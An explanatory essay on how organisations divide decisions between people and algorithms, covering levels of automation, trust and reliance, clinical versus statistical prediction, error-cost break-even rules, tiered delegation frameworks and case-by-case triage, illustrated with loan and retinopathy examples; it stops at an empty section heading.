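# Dividing decisions between people and algorithms: standards for the division and the problem of trust

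## What it means to divide decisions between people and algorithms

Dividing decisions between people and algorithms means settling, for a choice that an organisation makes repeatedly, which cases a person decides, which a computer program decides, and what each contributes to the other's work. For example, a lender receives applications, each with an income, a debt record and a purpose, and has to grant or refuse each one without knowing who will repay. A recurring choice about individual cases is a decision task. The loan officer who makes the choice, or who reviews the program's output, is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the decision subject.

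The lender has four basic options. The officer can decide alone, from the file. An advisory algorithm can supply a score or a recommendation, which the officer may follow or ignore. The algorithm can decide, with the officer able to override it. Or the algorithm can make an automated decision, which takes effect without any person judging the case.

These arrangements differ in speed. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, an overview of the human choices behind algorithmic decision support, observes that a program can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. At five minutes each, an officer gets through twelve an hour, so a lender would need 250 officers to match a program that handles 3,000. Meyer asks how much of that speed an organisation should give up so that a person sees every application. The answer also depends on accuracy,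 because a program that misjudges some kind of applicant repeats the error at the same speed.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Engineers faced this problem decades ago when they had to decide which jobs in a system should go to people and which to machines, a choice they called function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published lists of what people do better and what machines do better. These became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and the method is to assign each function to whichever is better at it. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes the lists as the standard method for such choices and quotes Fitts's remark that the "nebulous ability we call judgment" seemed to be unique to humans. A lender using this method would presumably have the program do the calculations and the loan officer handle applicants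 whose circumstances fit no category.

The lists are hard to apply. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Fitts and his co-authors already saw that a proper comparison would require a research programme to produce data on human performance. In 1985 the engineer Harold Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in allocation methods, because they relied on having large amounts of such data. Any list of comparative strengths is also limited to the machines of its time, and later critics attacked the idea that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work.

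Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels of automation. They were studying how people on the surface control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles, with more or less of the work left to a computer. The table below paraphrases the levels given in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019), which adapts a later version of the scale. Beside each level is an imagined loan decision.

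| Level | Who does what | The loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The officer reads the file, decides and writes the letter |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options | The screen lists every loan the lender sells, and refusal |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two or three offers that suit the applicant |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen recommends one offer, or refusal |
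| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer presses a button and the software sends the offer |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | The offer goes out in an hour unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The offer goes out and the officer gets a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked | The officer can look the case up |
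| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person | The officer hears only of cases that the software picks out |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | No officer has any part in the case |

An officer who decides alone is at level 1. Levels 2 to 5 are advice, since even at level 5 nothing happens until the officer agrees. With override, the officer has an hour at level 6 to stop a loan before it goes out, but at level 7 can only try to reverse it afterwards. If the officer opens the file during that hour, a person has judged the case. Otherwise the applicant has received an automated decision, whatever the lender's procedures call it. Wagner calls systems in which people serve only as a rubber stamp "quasi-automation".

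A single level of automation is still too coarse to describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In the loan office, acquiring information means fetching the applicant's debt record and proof of income, and analysing it means estimating the chance of default. Selecting a decision means choosing whether to grant the loan and on what terms, and carrying it out means sending the contract and paying out the money.

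A lender might almost completely automate collecting applicants' information and paying out loans, have a program estimate the risk, and leave the choice to an officer who sees a recommendation, which puts selection at level 4. Another might have its staff interview applicants and type in what they learn, then let a program choose. People and algorithms share the work at both lenders, but the two would treat an applicant with an unusual history quite differently. The functions are also not fully separate. If the first lender orders its officers to refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 8 per cent, the program makes the choice for those applicants, although officially it only does the analysis.

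Parasuraman and his co-authors argued that the level of automation should be chosen carefully because automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to read files and now reads scores has a new job, and much of it is judging when to believe the score.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

When an algorithm advises an officer, or the officer can override it, the quality of the lender's decisions depends on what the officer does with the output. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, opens with examples of overreliance, which is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting a system when it is right. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran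 aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a loan officer means acting on the score. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or even as being at risk. Lee and See resist these definitions because behaviour depends on more than trust. In the chain they borrow from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill can all intervene, so anyone who defines trust by behaviour will mistake the effects of these factors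 for trust.

An officer can rely on a program without trusting it. She may think its score treats self-employed applicants badly but follow it anyway, because she has forty files to clear by the end of the day and her manager wants a written justification for every departure from the score but none for agreement. Her record of agreement then looks the same as that of a colleague who trusts it.

Wagner describes something close to this at borders, where police receive statistical estimates of which travellers are likely to be criminals, based on passenger records and social media data. Officers are formally free to disregard these estimates, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they would ignore a lead from the system, partly because police forces use the searches to tune it. He bases this on conversations with people who know the practice and gives no count of searches, so his account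 is better evidence of how reliance without trust could arise than of how common it is. Time pressure is easier to document, and he cites an estimate from the EU's border agency that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

People can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Meyer cites a review of decision support in clinics, which found that practitioners used the systems in an average of 34.2 per cent of the events where they could have. That figure measures reliance, so a hospital cannot tell from it alone whether its doctors doubt the advice or are too busy to call it up, and those two problems need very different remedies.

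Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Lee and See use the word to mean the automation's capability, and they group the information a person can use to judge it into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, such as how often its past predictions of default came true. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the applicants being assessed. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the lender is using it as they intended. A score designed to predict missed credit-card payments may be poor at predicting missed mortgage payments, however well it has performed on cards.

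Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, and the match has to hold for each kind of case. In an invented example, the program judges 90 of every 100 salaried applicants correctly but only 60 of every 100 self-employed ones, and four applicants in five are salaried. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 in 100. An officer who expects it to be right 84 times in 100, whoever is applying, has calibrated trust on average, but she trusts it slightly too little with salaried applicants and far too much with self-employed ones. She is therefore likely to override some good recommendations and accept many bad ones.

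Lee and See would say this officer's trust lacks resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes; her trust stays at 84 while the program's accuracy ranges from 60 to 90. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An officer with high functional specificity might trust the program to fetch debt records correctly but doubt its risk estimates. An officer with high temporal specificity would trust those estimates less once a recession had made her applicants unlike the borrowers in the program's training data.

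All of this concerns the decision-maker, but the applicant's position is different. In Lee and See's account, the question of trust arises only when one party depends on another to achieve its own goals. The officer depends on the program to pick out loans that will be repaid, while the applicant depends on it to be judged correctly and to get credit on fair terms. A program can serve the officer's goal well and the applicant's badly, for example by refusing a whole group of mostly reliable borrowers because the few defaults among them are expensive. Over a year the officer sees how thousands of the program's predictions turn out, whereas an applicant sees one decision and has to rely on what the lender discloses about the program's process and purpose. The applicant also can't override the program, and if refused can only complain, appeal or try another lender. Evidence that officers trust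 a system is therefore not evidence that applicants accept it.

### The demand for a standard

The lender cannot determine which arrangement to adopt from any of these distinctions. Meyer's overview finds that organisations reach their arrangements through a series of largely unstated human decisions, starting with which tasks to support at all. Mackeprang and colleagues describe a long-standing habit in software development of automating as many functions as the technology permits, and urge designers to ask what a computer should do instead of what it can do.

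In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Vasant Dhar (2016) wrote that there was no framework for evaluating which decisions people should be comfortable delegating to algorithms and which they should keep. Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University with long experience building prediction systems for finance, healthcare and other fields, found this surprising given the stakes.

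Taken literally, the complaint goes too far. Sixteen years earlier, Parasuraman and his co-authors had offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. But the model is a procedure that leaves room for judgment. According to Mackeprang and colleagues, the designer considers how each level of automation would affect human performance, weighs criteria such as reliability, operating cost and safety, and then sets upper and lower bounds on the level. The list of criteria is open-ended, and the procedure does not specify how to weigh, for example, an hour of a loan officer's time against the wrongful refusal of an applicant. Two careful designers could therefore follow it for the same loan office and reach different bounds.

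The same difficulty affects four allocation rules that Price proposed in 1985 and that Meyer applies to algorithms. The law may require a person or a machine to do the job. If it doesn't, the job may go to whichever does it better, whichever gives the best return for its cost, or whichever best serves the feelings and understanding of the people involved. These rules can easily conflict. For a loan, the program may be cheaper and predict default better, while applicants want a person. Meyer leaves the relative weights to the people in charge, who will often have little evidence to guide them. He cites a review of computerised decision support in hospitals that identified 1,836 papers from 2010 to 2021, of which 9 dealt with the cost of implementing such a system.

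An explicit standard would specify in advance which facts about a decision determine whether a person or an algorithm makes it, so that an auditor or a refused applicant could check the lender's choice against the standard. It would also have to account for trust, which Dhar called the central issue in remarks reported by NYU CDS, his university's data science centre. By trust he meant people's willingness to turn control over to a machine. A lender can assign a task to the right program and still lose the benefit if its officers overrule the program when it is right.

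There are four competing answers to the demand. The first, used in Dhar's map of decisions, is to give the algorithm the tasks where its mistakes are rare enough given the harm each one does. The second, triage, is to divide applications within the same task, sending each one to the algorithm or an officer according to which is likely to judge it better. The third is to keep certain decisions with people however accurate the algorithm becomes, on the ground that the person affected is owed a human judgement. The fourth is to test whole arrangements of officer, algorithm and procedure against one another and keep the one that produces the best decisions, instead of fixing a division in advance.

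## The case for dividing by error rate and cost of error

On this view, a decision should go to the person or the algorithm, whichever has the lower expected loss. Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost, plus the cost of making the decision. A lender who accepts this starts with no preference between loan officers and programs, and has to find out how often each gets loans wrong. Much of the evidence on such questions comes from psychology, where researchers have compared people's predictions with those of formulas for almost a century.

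### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each one, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

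Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the comparison between clinical and statistical prediction famous in a 1954 book. In clinical prediction, someone thinks over the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the evidence. The two differ in how they combine evidence, whatever its source. If a loan officer interviewed an applicant, rated her candour from 1 to 5 and entered the rating in a formula, the prediction would still be statistical.

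Meehl found about 20 studies. After correcting one that he had wrongly scored for the clinicians, Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the people in every study, although the people often had more information. In a 1943 study, for example, counsellors predicted new college students' grades from an interview, test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. An equation using only an aptitude score and high-school grades was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

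*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later review, covered 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnosis to parole violation. The reviewers included only studies in which the person and the formula predicted the same cases and the person had at least as much information as the formula. They counted a result as a clear win if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50 and 60 per cent. The formula won in 64 studies and the person in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The formula's 64 wins are 47 per cent of the studies, the highest share the review reports; other analyses of the data put it as low as 33 per cent.

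The reviewers had hoped to find areas where people do better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Experience and professional training also made little or no difference to how well people did against the formulas.

Grove and Meehl argue that a formula can beat an expert who sees the same facts because the expert gives the facts the wrong weights and applies those weights inconsistently. The weights may matter less than one would expect. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight predicts numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. One of his examples rates a marriage by subtracting how often the couple argues from how often they have sex. As Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, all 12 unhappy couples in a colleague's data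 fought more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite. The rule therefore sorts 40 of 42 couples correctly, but the sample is small and the couples' happiness was already known. Across the 136 studies, however, formulas with properly estimated weights did better than simple sums.

Bishop and Trout go furthest, concluding that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to a formula that a bright child could apply. The evidence supports them on accuracy, at least for outcomes that someone can score. But people and formulas are often about equally accurate, and then the choice depends on cost. Meehl calculated that reaching a decision in a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl also give an example where the person is cheaper.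 An automated interpretation of a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes, or $5 to $20 of paid time.

### Dhar's map and its frontier

These studies compare error rates but not the cost of errors. Dhar maps decision tasks by both. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance today's best predictive systems perform. A coin toss is at the far left, followed by long-term investing, short-term and high-frequency trading, and then card-fraud detection and spam filtering. Driverless cars are near the right because the physics of driving is well understood. Dhar placed the tasks using judgement based on his own experience.

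The vertical axis is the cost per error. Spam filters and driverless cars both score fairly high on predictability, but a message in the wrong folder does almost no harm and a crash can kill. Dhar draws an upward-sloping line across the map, the automation frontier, to show that a task with a higher cost per error needs higher predictability before a machine should take it over. Online advertising lies below the line, where automation is acceptable. Predicting diabetes lies above it because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and a false alarm leads to needless tests and drugs, so doctors still judge the risk.

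Tasks can cross the frontier. Better data and algorithms move a task to the right, and Dhar expected genomic data to do this for diabetes. New regulatory burdens raise the cost of an error and move the task up, while limits on liability move it down. He thought such limits could also help an insurance market for driverless cars develop, and so reduce the cost of error further. If the public stopped supporting drone warfare, the cost to the government of each mistaken strike would rise.

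Liability rules often change who pays for a mistake without changing how much harm it does. If a new law capped the compensation owed to wrongly refused borrowers, the lender's cost per error would fall and its loan decisions would move towards automation on the map, although the refused applicants would be no better off. A lender using the map to defend its choice to the public would have to count the applicants' losses as well as its own.

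The map also leaves out how well people do the same task. Dhar says that people typically do no better than chance at long-term investing. So although the low predictability of markets is a reason to distrust an investment algorithm, it doesn't justify preferring a fund manager.

### The break-even rule

A short calculation fills the gap. Let eA be the algorithm's error rate, eH the officer's error rate, C the cost of an error, and r the cost of having the officer review one case. The algorithm's expected loss per case is C × eA, and the officer's is C × eH + r. The lender should automate when

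C × eA < C × eH + r.

Rearranged, this becomes C × (eA − eH) < r. The left side is the average cost per case of the algorithm's extra mistakes, and the right side is what the lender saves per case by not paying the officer to review it. If the algorithm makes more mistakes than the officer, the two sides are equal at the break-even cost per error, C = r ÷ (eA − eH).

Suppose an algorithm gets 8 per cent of loan decisions wrong, a loan officer gets 5 per cent wrong, and each review by the officer costs 30. Review lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points, so it saves money only if the average error costs more than 30 ÷ 0.03 = 1,000.

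| Cost of one error | Algorithm's expected loss per loan | Officer's expected loss per loan, with review | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 25 + 30 = 55 | Algorithm |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 400 | 250 + 30 = 280 | Officer |

The lender should therefore automate small loans and keep its officers for large ones, provided that the error rates are the same for small and large loans. If the algorithm's error rate fell to 6 per cent, the break-even cost would rise to 3,000. As the algorithm's rate approaches the officer's, the break-even cost rises without limit, so the frontier on a map like Dhar's curves upward more and more steeply.

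If the algorithm errs no more often than the officer, the left side of the inequality is zero or negative, so there is no break-even point and the algorithm is the better choice at any cost per error, as long as review costs something. If it errs less often, higher stakes strengthen the case for it. Suppose the rates were reversed, with the algorithm wrong on 5 per cent of loans and the officer on 8 per cent. If an error costs 5,000, sending a loan to the officer adds 150 in expected error costs and 30 in review costs. Someone who wants a person to decide because the stakes are high therefore has to show that the person makes fewer mistakes, or give a reason unrelated to mistakes.

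All the numbers must describe the work as the lender actually does it. If the officer sees the algorithm's recommendation before deciding, eH must be the error rate of the officer and the algorithm together, which can differ from the rate of either alone.

### The HAIF matrix and the criteria-based rubric

Few organisations know all four numbers for every task, so some frameworks use ratings instead. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a Human–AI Integration Framework for teams that delegate work to AI, such as writing code or drafting reports. The team rates how well defined each task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has performed on that type of task. Only results on that type of task count towards the last rating, so a system new to it starts as "unproven" however capable it is elsewhere.

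The team uses the ratings to assign a task to one of four tiers. At tier 1 a person does the work with AI support. At tier 2 the system produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At tier 3 a person checks a sample, initially 20 per cent. At tier 4 the system works alone within set limits, subject to periodic audits. For the most sensitive tasks, the team excludes AI altogether.

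| The task and the system's record on it | Minor error | Moderate error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, moderately verifiable, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
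| Moderately defined and verifiable, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

Across each row of the matrix, autonomy falls or stays level as errors become more serious, so the matrix is a stepped version of Dhar's frontier. But it leaves out the person's error rate, so a system with a mature record on a well-defined, easily verified task still needs full human review if an error would be serious, even if the reviewer makes more mistakes than the system. Bara answers that reviewers only have to verify the work, which is generally easier than producing it. He concedes that some systems will exceed anyone's ability to verify them, and for those he recommends automated testing or formal verification instead of a review for show.

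The matrix also lacks rows for some cases, such as a well-defined, easily verified task on which the system's record is still "emerging". Bara has not tested the framework in the field, and he describes its thresholds as informed estimates.

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, used at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its rubric has 18 criteria, including complexity, uncertainty, the stakes, whether workers need to keep their skills, and whether they enjoy the task. Each answer earns 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours sustained back-and-forth between person and machine. The researchers weighted and added up the points for nine tasks in three scientific workflows. Photographing museum specimens scored 16, which made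 it the best candidate for automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, which suggested an advisory system, and three scored 35, which suggested collaboration.

Adding up points lets a low score on one criterion offset a high score on another. The researchers had marked the photography as high-stakes, yet their scoring selected it for automation because it was routine in most other respects. Bara's matrix would have allowed tier 2 at most. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that criteria interact, that an ethical reason for human control might override all the others, and that using the total to decide what to automate may be too simple. Two researchers scoring the same task gave opposite answers about 20 per cent of the time and settled their differences by discussion.

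The rubric includes the effects on workers, which the matrix leaves to a separate rule that teams must periodically do delegated work by hand. But by design it leaves out how good the available AI is, so its scores would stay the same if a system's error rate halved. The matrix is closer to what a lender needs to reduce expected loss, but the lender would have to add a column for how often its own officers are wrong.

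### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. A sociologist's equation gives a 0.84 probability that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his thigh bone and is immobilised in a hip cast, and should now ignore the equation. Each such fact may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a large number of cases.

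Defenders of formulas accept the example but deny that it generalises. Grove and Meehl argue from arithmetic. If an officer and an algorithm each judge 1,000 loans and disagree on 100, they score the same on the other 900. If the officer is right in 60 of the disagreements and the algorithm in 40, she finishes 20 ahead. Since people almost never finish ahead in the studies, Grove and Meehl conclude that people's overrides tend to be wrong. That is slightly too strong, because many studies end in ties, where the overrides must have been right about as often as wrong. Even so, overrides that are right only half the time don't justify the cost of a review.

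The broken leg is a special case because anyone can verify a hip cast, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is practically certain. When a parole board overrides a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its effect are less clear.

The reply allows for some overrides. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that people also disagree with a formula because they weight the ordinary facts badly, and that those mistakes could hide a smaller number of justified overrides. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised setting a high threshold for overriding. A lender could do this by letting officers override the formula only on the basis of verifiable facts with an obvious effect, such as proof that the debt record belongs to someone else with the same name.

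### Rare and novel cases

Dhar considered unfamiliar cases perhaps the biggest challenge for machines that learn from data. People apply common sense to bizarre situations, but nobody can be sure what a machine has learned or what it will do. An average error rate is a poor guide to such cases, because they are too rare to affect it much and errors in them could be unusually costly.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, question whether rare cases should therefore go to people. They model a choice between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. They speculate that machines may handle the most common situations, because experience has shown what to do, and also the rarest, because no one can predict well enough to improve on a standard safe response. People would handle the situations in between, where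 a good prediction exists but someone still has to work out the best action.

A lender could apply this by having the program refuse, or put on hold, any application unlike those it has processed before. This works only if the program can detect unfamiliar applications and the default is safe. Refusing a loan is safe for the lender, but it may be a disaster for an applicant with an unusual history and an urgent need. The economists' argument is therefore strongest where a harmless default exists. Where there isn't one, the lender needs a way to identify unfamiliar cases and send them to an officer, which already means dividing the task by case.

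### Errors of different kinds

The break-even rule uses one cost for all errors, but granting a bad loan and refusing a good applicant are different mistakes. Burgess's psychiatrists did better than the formula on one kind of parolee and worse on the other, which shows that a person and an algorithm can make different kinds of mistakes.

A lender can extend the rule by pricing each kind of error separately. Suppose that in every 100 applications the algorithm grants 1 bad loan and refuses 7 good applicants, while the officer grants 4 bad loans and refuses 1 good applicant. Their total error rates are still 8 and 5 per cent. A bad loan costs 5,000, and a wrongful refusal costs the lender 200 in lost profit. The algorithm's expected loss is then 50 + 14 = 64 per application, and the officer's is 200 + 2 + 30 = 232. The algorithm is much cheaper even though it makes more mistakes. But if the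 lender also counts the applicant's loss, and puts the cost of a wrongful refusal above 3,000, the officer is the better choice.

So the result depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which error rates don't measure. Agrawal and colleagues use the word "judgment" for working this out, and they assume that only people can do it. For example, a bank that cannot tell whether a card payment is fraudulent has to know how bad it is to block an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through. Defenders of the expected-loss view can accept this, because people can set these values once, as policy, and leave the program to apply them. An officer who decides case by case also trades one kind of mistake against the other, but without writing down how much weight each gets.

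### Outcomes that no one can score

Measuring an error rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A lender learns whether the people it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Many decisions, such as which of two sound research proposals to fund, may have no agreed outcome to judge them by. The comparative studies offer little help here, since Grove and his co-authors left out any study whose results they could not express as a measure of accuracy.

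Grove and Meehl reply that people who decide without tracking their results have no better claim to accuracy. They call clinical experience "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when a professional tells the anecdotes. This is a fair answer to a loan officer who says she simply knows a good borrower, but it does not show that the algorithm is better. Without error rates, the lender cannot apply the break-even rule and needs another way to choose. One option is Bara's matrix, which assigns hard-to-verify tasks to people, with AI as support at most, but this is a cautious default that does not come from comparing losses.

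### Error rates that go out of date

An algorithm's measured error rate may no longer apply if a lender changes the model or uses it on different applicants. Grove and Meehl considered the second problem when clinicians objected that a formula developed elsewhere might not suit their patients. If a formula is 20 per cent more accurate than clinicians in several studies, they argue, it could lose 10 per cent in a new clinic and still be ahead. Clinics also hire new staff with different training, so the human error rate is no more permanent. A clinic can check a formula on its own patients just by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

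A few hundred cases would be enough to detect a large gap, but the gap in the loan example is only 3 percentage points. By a standard calculation, a lender would need about 1,000 scored decisions each from the officer and the algorithm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Loans can also take years to default, by which time the lender may have replaced the model. The lender can run the new model on old applications, but it knows the outcomes only of those it granted.

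Bara's framework deals with change by moving a task between tiers as the system's record changes. He recommends at least three error-checking cycles before a task moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. A single critical error sends the task down at once, and any team member can trigger the demotion without approval. When the system changes, its record changes, and so does the task's tier. The officers' error rate needs the same attention, because people lose skill at work they no longer do. In Bara's illustrative scenario, a developer admits after months of delegation to not having written a unit test from scratch for three months, and the team schedules a round of testing without AI.

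## The case for dividing case by case

The break-even rule compares an officer and an algorithm by their average error over a whole task, then gives the task to one of them. Defenders of triage think decisions should be divided by case instead. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than people on average may make far more on some kinds of case, and one that makes more mistakes on average may still be more accurate on most cases. If a lender can tell in advance on which applications its program is less accurate than its officers, it can send those to the officers and leave the rest to the program.

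### Easy and hard loans

In the earlier example, the loan algorithm got 8 per cent of decisions wrong and the officer got 5 per cent. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 applications are easy because they come from salaried people with long credit records, and the other 200 are hard because they come from people with irregular incomes or no credit history. The algorithm gets 2 per cent of the easy applications and 32 per cent of the hard ones wrong. The officer gets 4 per cent of the easy ones and 9 per cent of the hard ones wrong.

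| Who decides | Errors on 800 easy loans | Errors on 200 hard loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides all | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Officer decides all | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Algorithm takes the easy loans, officer the hard ones | 16 | 18 | 34 |

The split produces fewer errors than either the officer or the algorithm alone, and the officer reads 200 files instead of 1,000. It also costs less. If an error costs 5,000 and a review costs 30, the split costs 176 per loan, against 280 for the officer alone and 400 for the algorithm alone. If an error costs only 500, full automation is cheaper than the officer alone, but the split is cheaper still, at 23 per loan against 40 for full automation. For the hard loans, review pays for itself once an error costs more than about 130.

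The gain depends on the officer and the algorithm making mistakes on different loans. If the officer also erred on 32 per cent of the hard loans, sending them to her would not reduce the number of errors. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models'. Instructing the models to focus on factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A lender should therefore measure how far the officer's and the algorithm's errors overlap on its own loans before it counts on a gain like the one in the table.

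### Triage as an optimisation problem

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, gave this idea a general mathematical form. For each case x, let g(x) be the algorithm's expected error, and let f(x, k) be people's expected error when they spend k units of effort on the case. A unit might be five minutes of an officer's time or one doctor's opinion. The organisation has a budget of B units. It chooses a set S of cases to leave entirely to the algorithm, and an amount of effort k(x) for each case in the remaining set T, so as to minimise

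Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k(x)) over T, subject to Σ k(x) over T ≤ B.

Full automation puts every case in S. The traditional arrangement puts every case in T, though the organisation can still choose to spend more effort on some cases than on others by asking for second opinions.

An exact solution would require knowing how people's accuracy on each case improves with effort, which nobody does. Raghu and colleagues simplify by giving every case in T the same effort. If the budget averages c units per case and the algorithm takes a fraction α of the cases, each remaining case gets c ÷ (1 − α) units. The triage score of a case is then

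f(x, c ÷ (1 − α)) − g(x),

which is people's expected error at that level of effort minus the algorithm's. The organisation ranks the cases by this score, gives the algorithm the fraction α with the highest scores, and repeats the exercise for other values of α to find the best one.

In the loan example, an easy application scores 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points and a hard one scores 9 − 32 = −23, so the algorithm gets the easy ones. If the lender keeps paying for 1,000 readings, each of the 200 hard files can have five. If the extra attention cuts the officers' error rate on hard files from 9 to 6 per cent, the total falls from 34 errors to 28. The lender could instead use triage to save money, by paying for one reading of each hard file and accepting 34 errors, which would save the wages for the other 800 readings.

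Some organisations may regard an algorithm's error as worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct, or because the people who receive the decisions prefer a person to make them. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight, λ. With λ = 2, the algorithm's 16 errors on easy loans count as 32, as many as the officer would make. At any higher weight, the officer should take the easy loans as a group, if we ignore her pay. But the algorithm may make no mistakes on a smaller group of very easy loans. Zero errors count as zero at any weight, so these loans stay with the algorithm even if the lender strongly prefers human decisions.

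### The eye-disease study

Raghu and colleagues tested this on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar that can cause blindness but is treatable if doctors catch it early. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or above needs a specialist. Earlier work had shown that a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, could outperform eye doctors on average. The researchers used photographs that many doctors had graded separately and that a group of doctors had then discussed until they agreed on a grade. The researchers treated the agreed grade as the truth.

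The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5 per cent. Giving every photograph to the algorithm reduced it to about 4 per cent, and triage reduced it to about 3.5 per cent. The reduction from triage was therefore about a third larger than the reduction from full automation.

Part of the gain came from the algorithm's uneven performance. It made no errors on about 40 per cent of the photographs and far more errors than its average on a small group. Doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only about 5 per cent of the photographs, so handing cases back to them could help only modestly. The rest of the gain came from the effort that automation freed. If the algorithm takes two-thirds of the photographs, doctors who would have given one opinion on every photograph can give three on each of those left, and two doctors can outvote a third who makes a mistake.

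The researchers first sorted the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty, which can be calculated from any such program's output as m × (1 − m), where m is the estimated probability that the patient needs a specialist. This value is largest when m is one half and close to zero when m is near 0 or 1. Leaving the photographs with the lowest values to the algorithm worked better than either full automation or doctors alone. They did better still by training two more networks, one to predict where doctors would disagree with one another and one to predict where the algorithm would disagree with the doctors. The algorithm made no errors on the first 35 per cent of photographs when they were ranked by uncertainty alone, and none on the first 44 per cent when they were ranked by the two networks. The researchers found these limits using the same photographs on which they counted the errors, so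 a clinic applying them to new patients should expect a few errors.

When the researchers ranked the photographs by the true difference in error rates, which no clinic could know in advance, the results were much better still. They concluded that work on predicting errors might be worth more than further small improvements in diagnosis. All of these figures come from stored grades, and no doctor worked under the new arrangement, so the study shows what triage could achieve if doctors graded the hard photographs exactly as they had before.

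### The reject option and learning to defer

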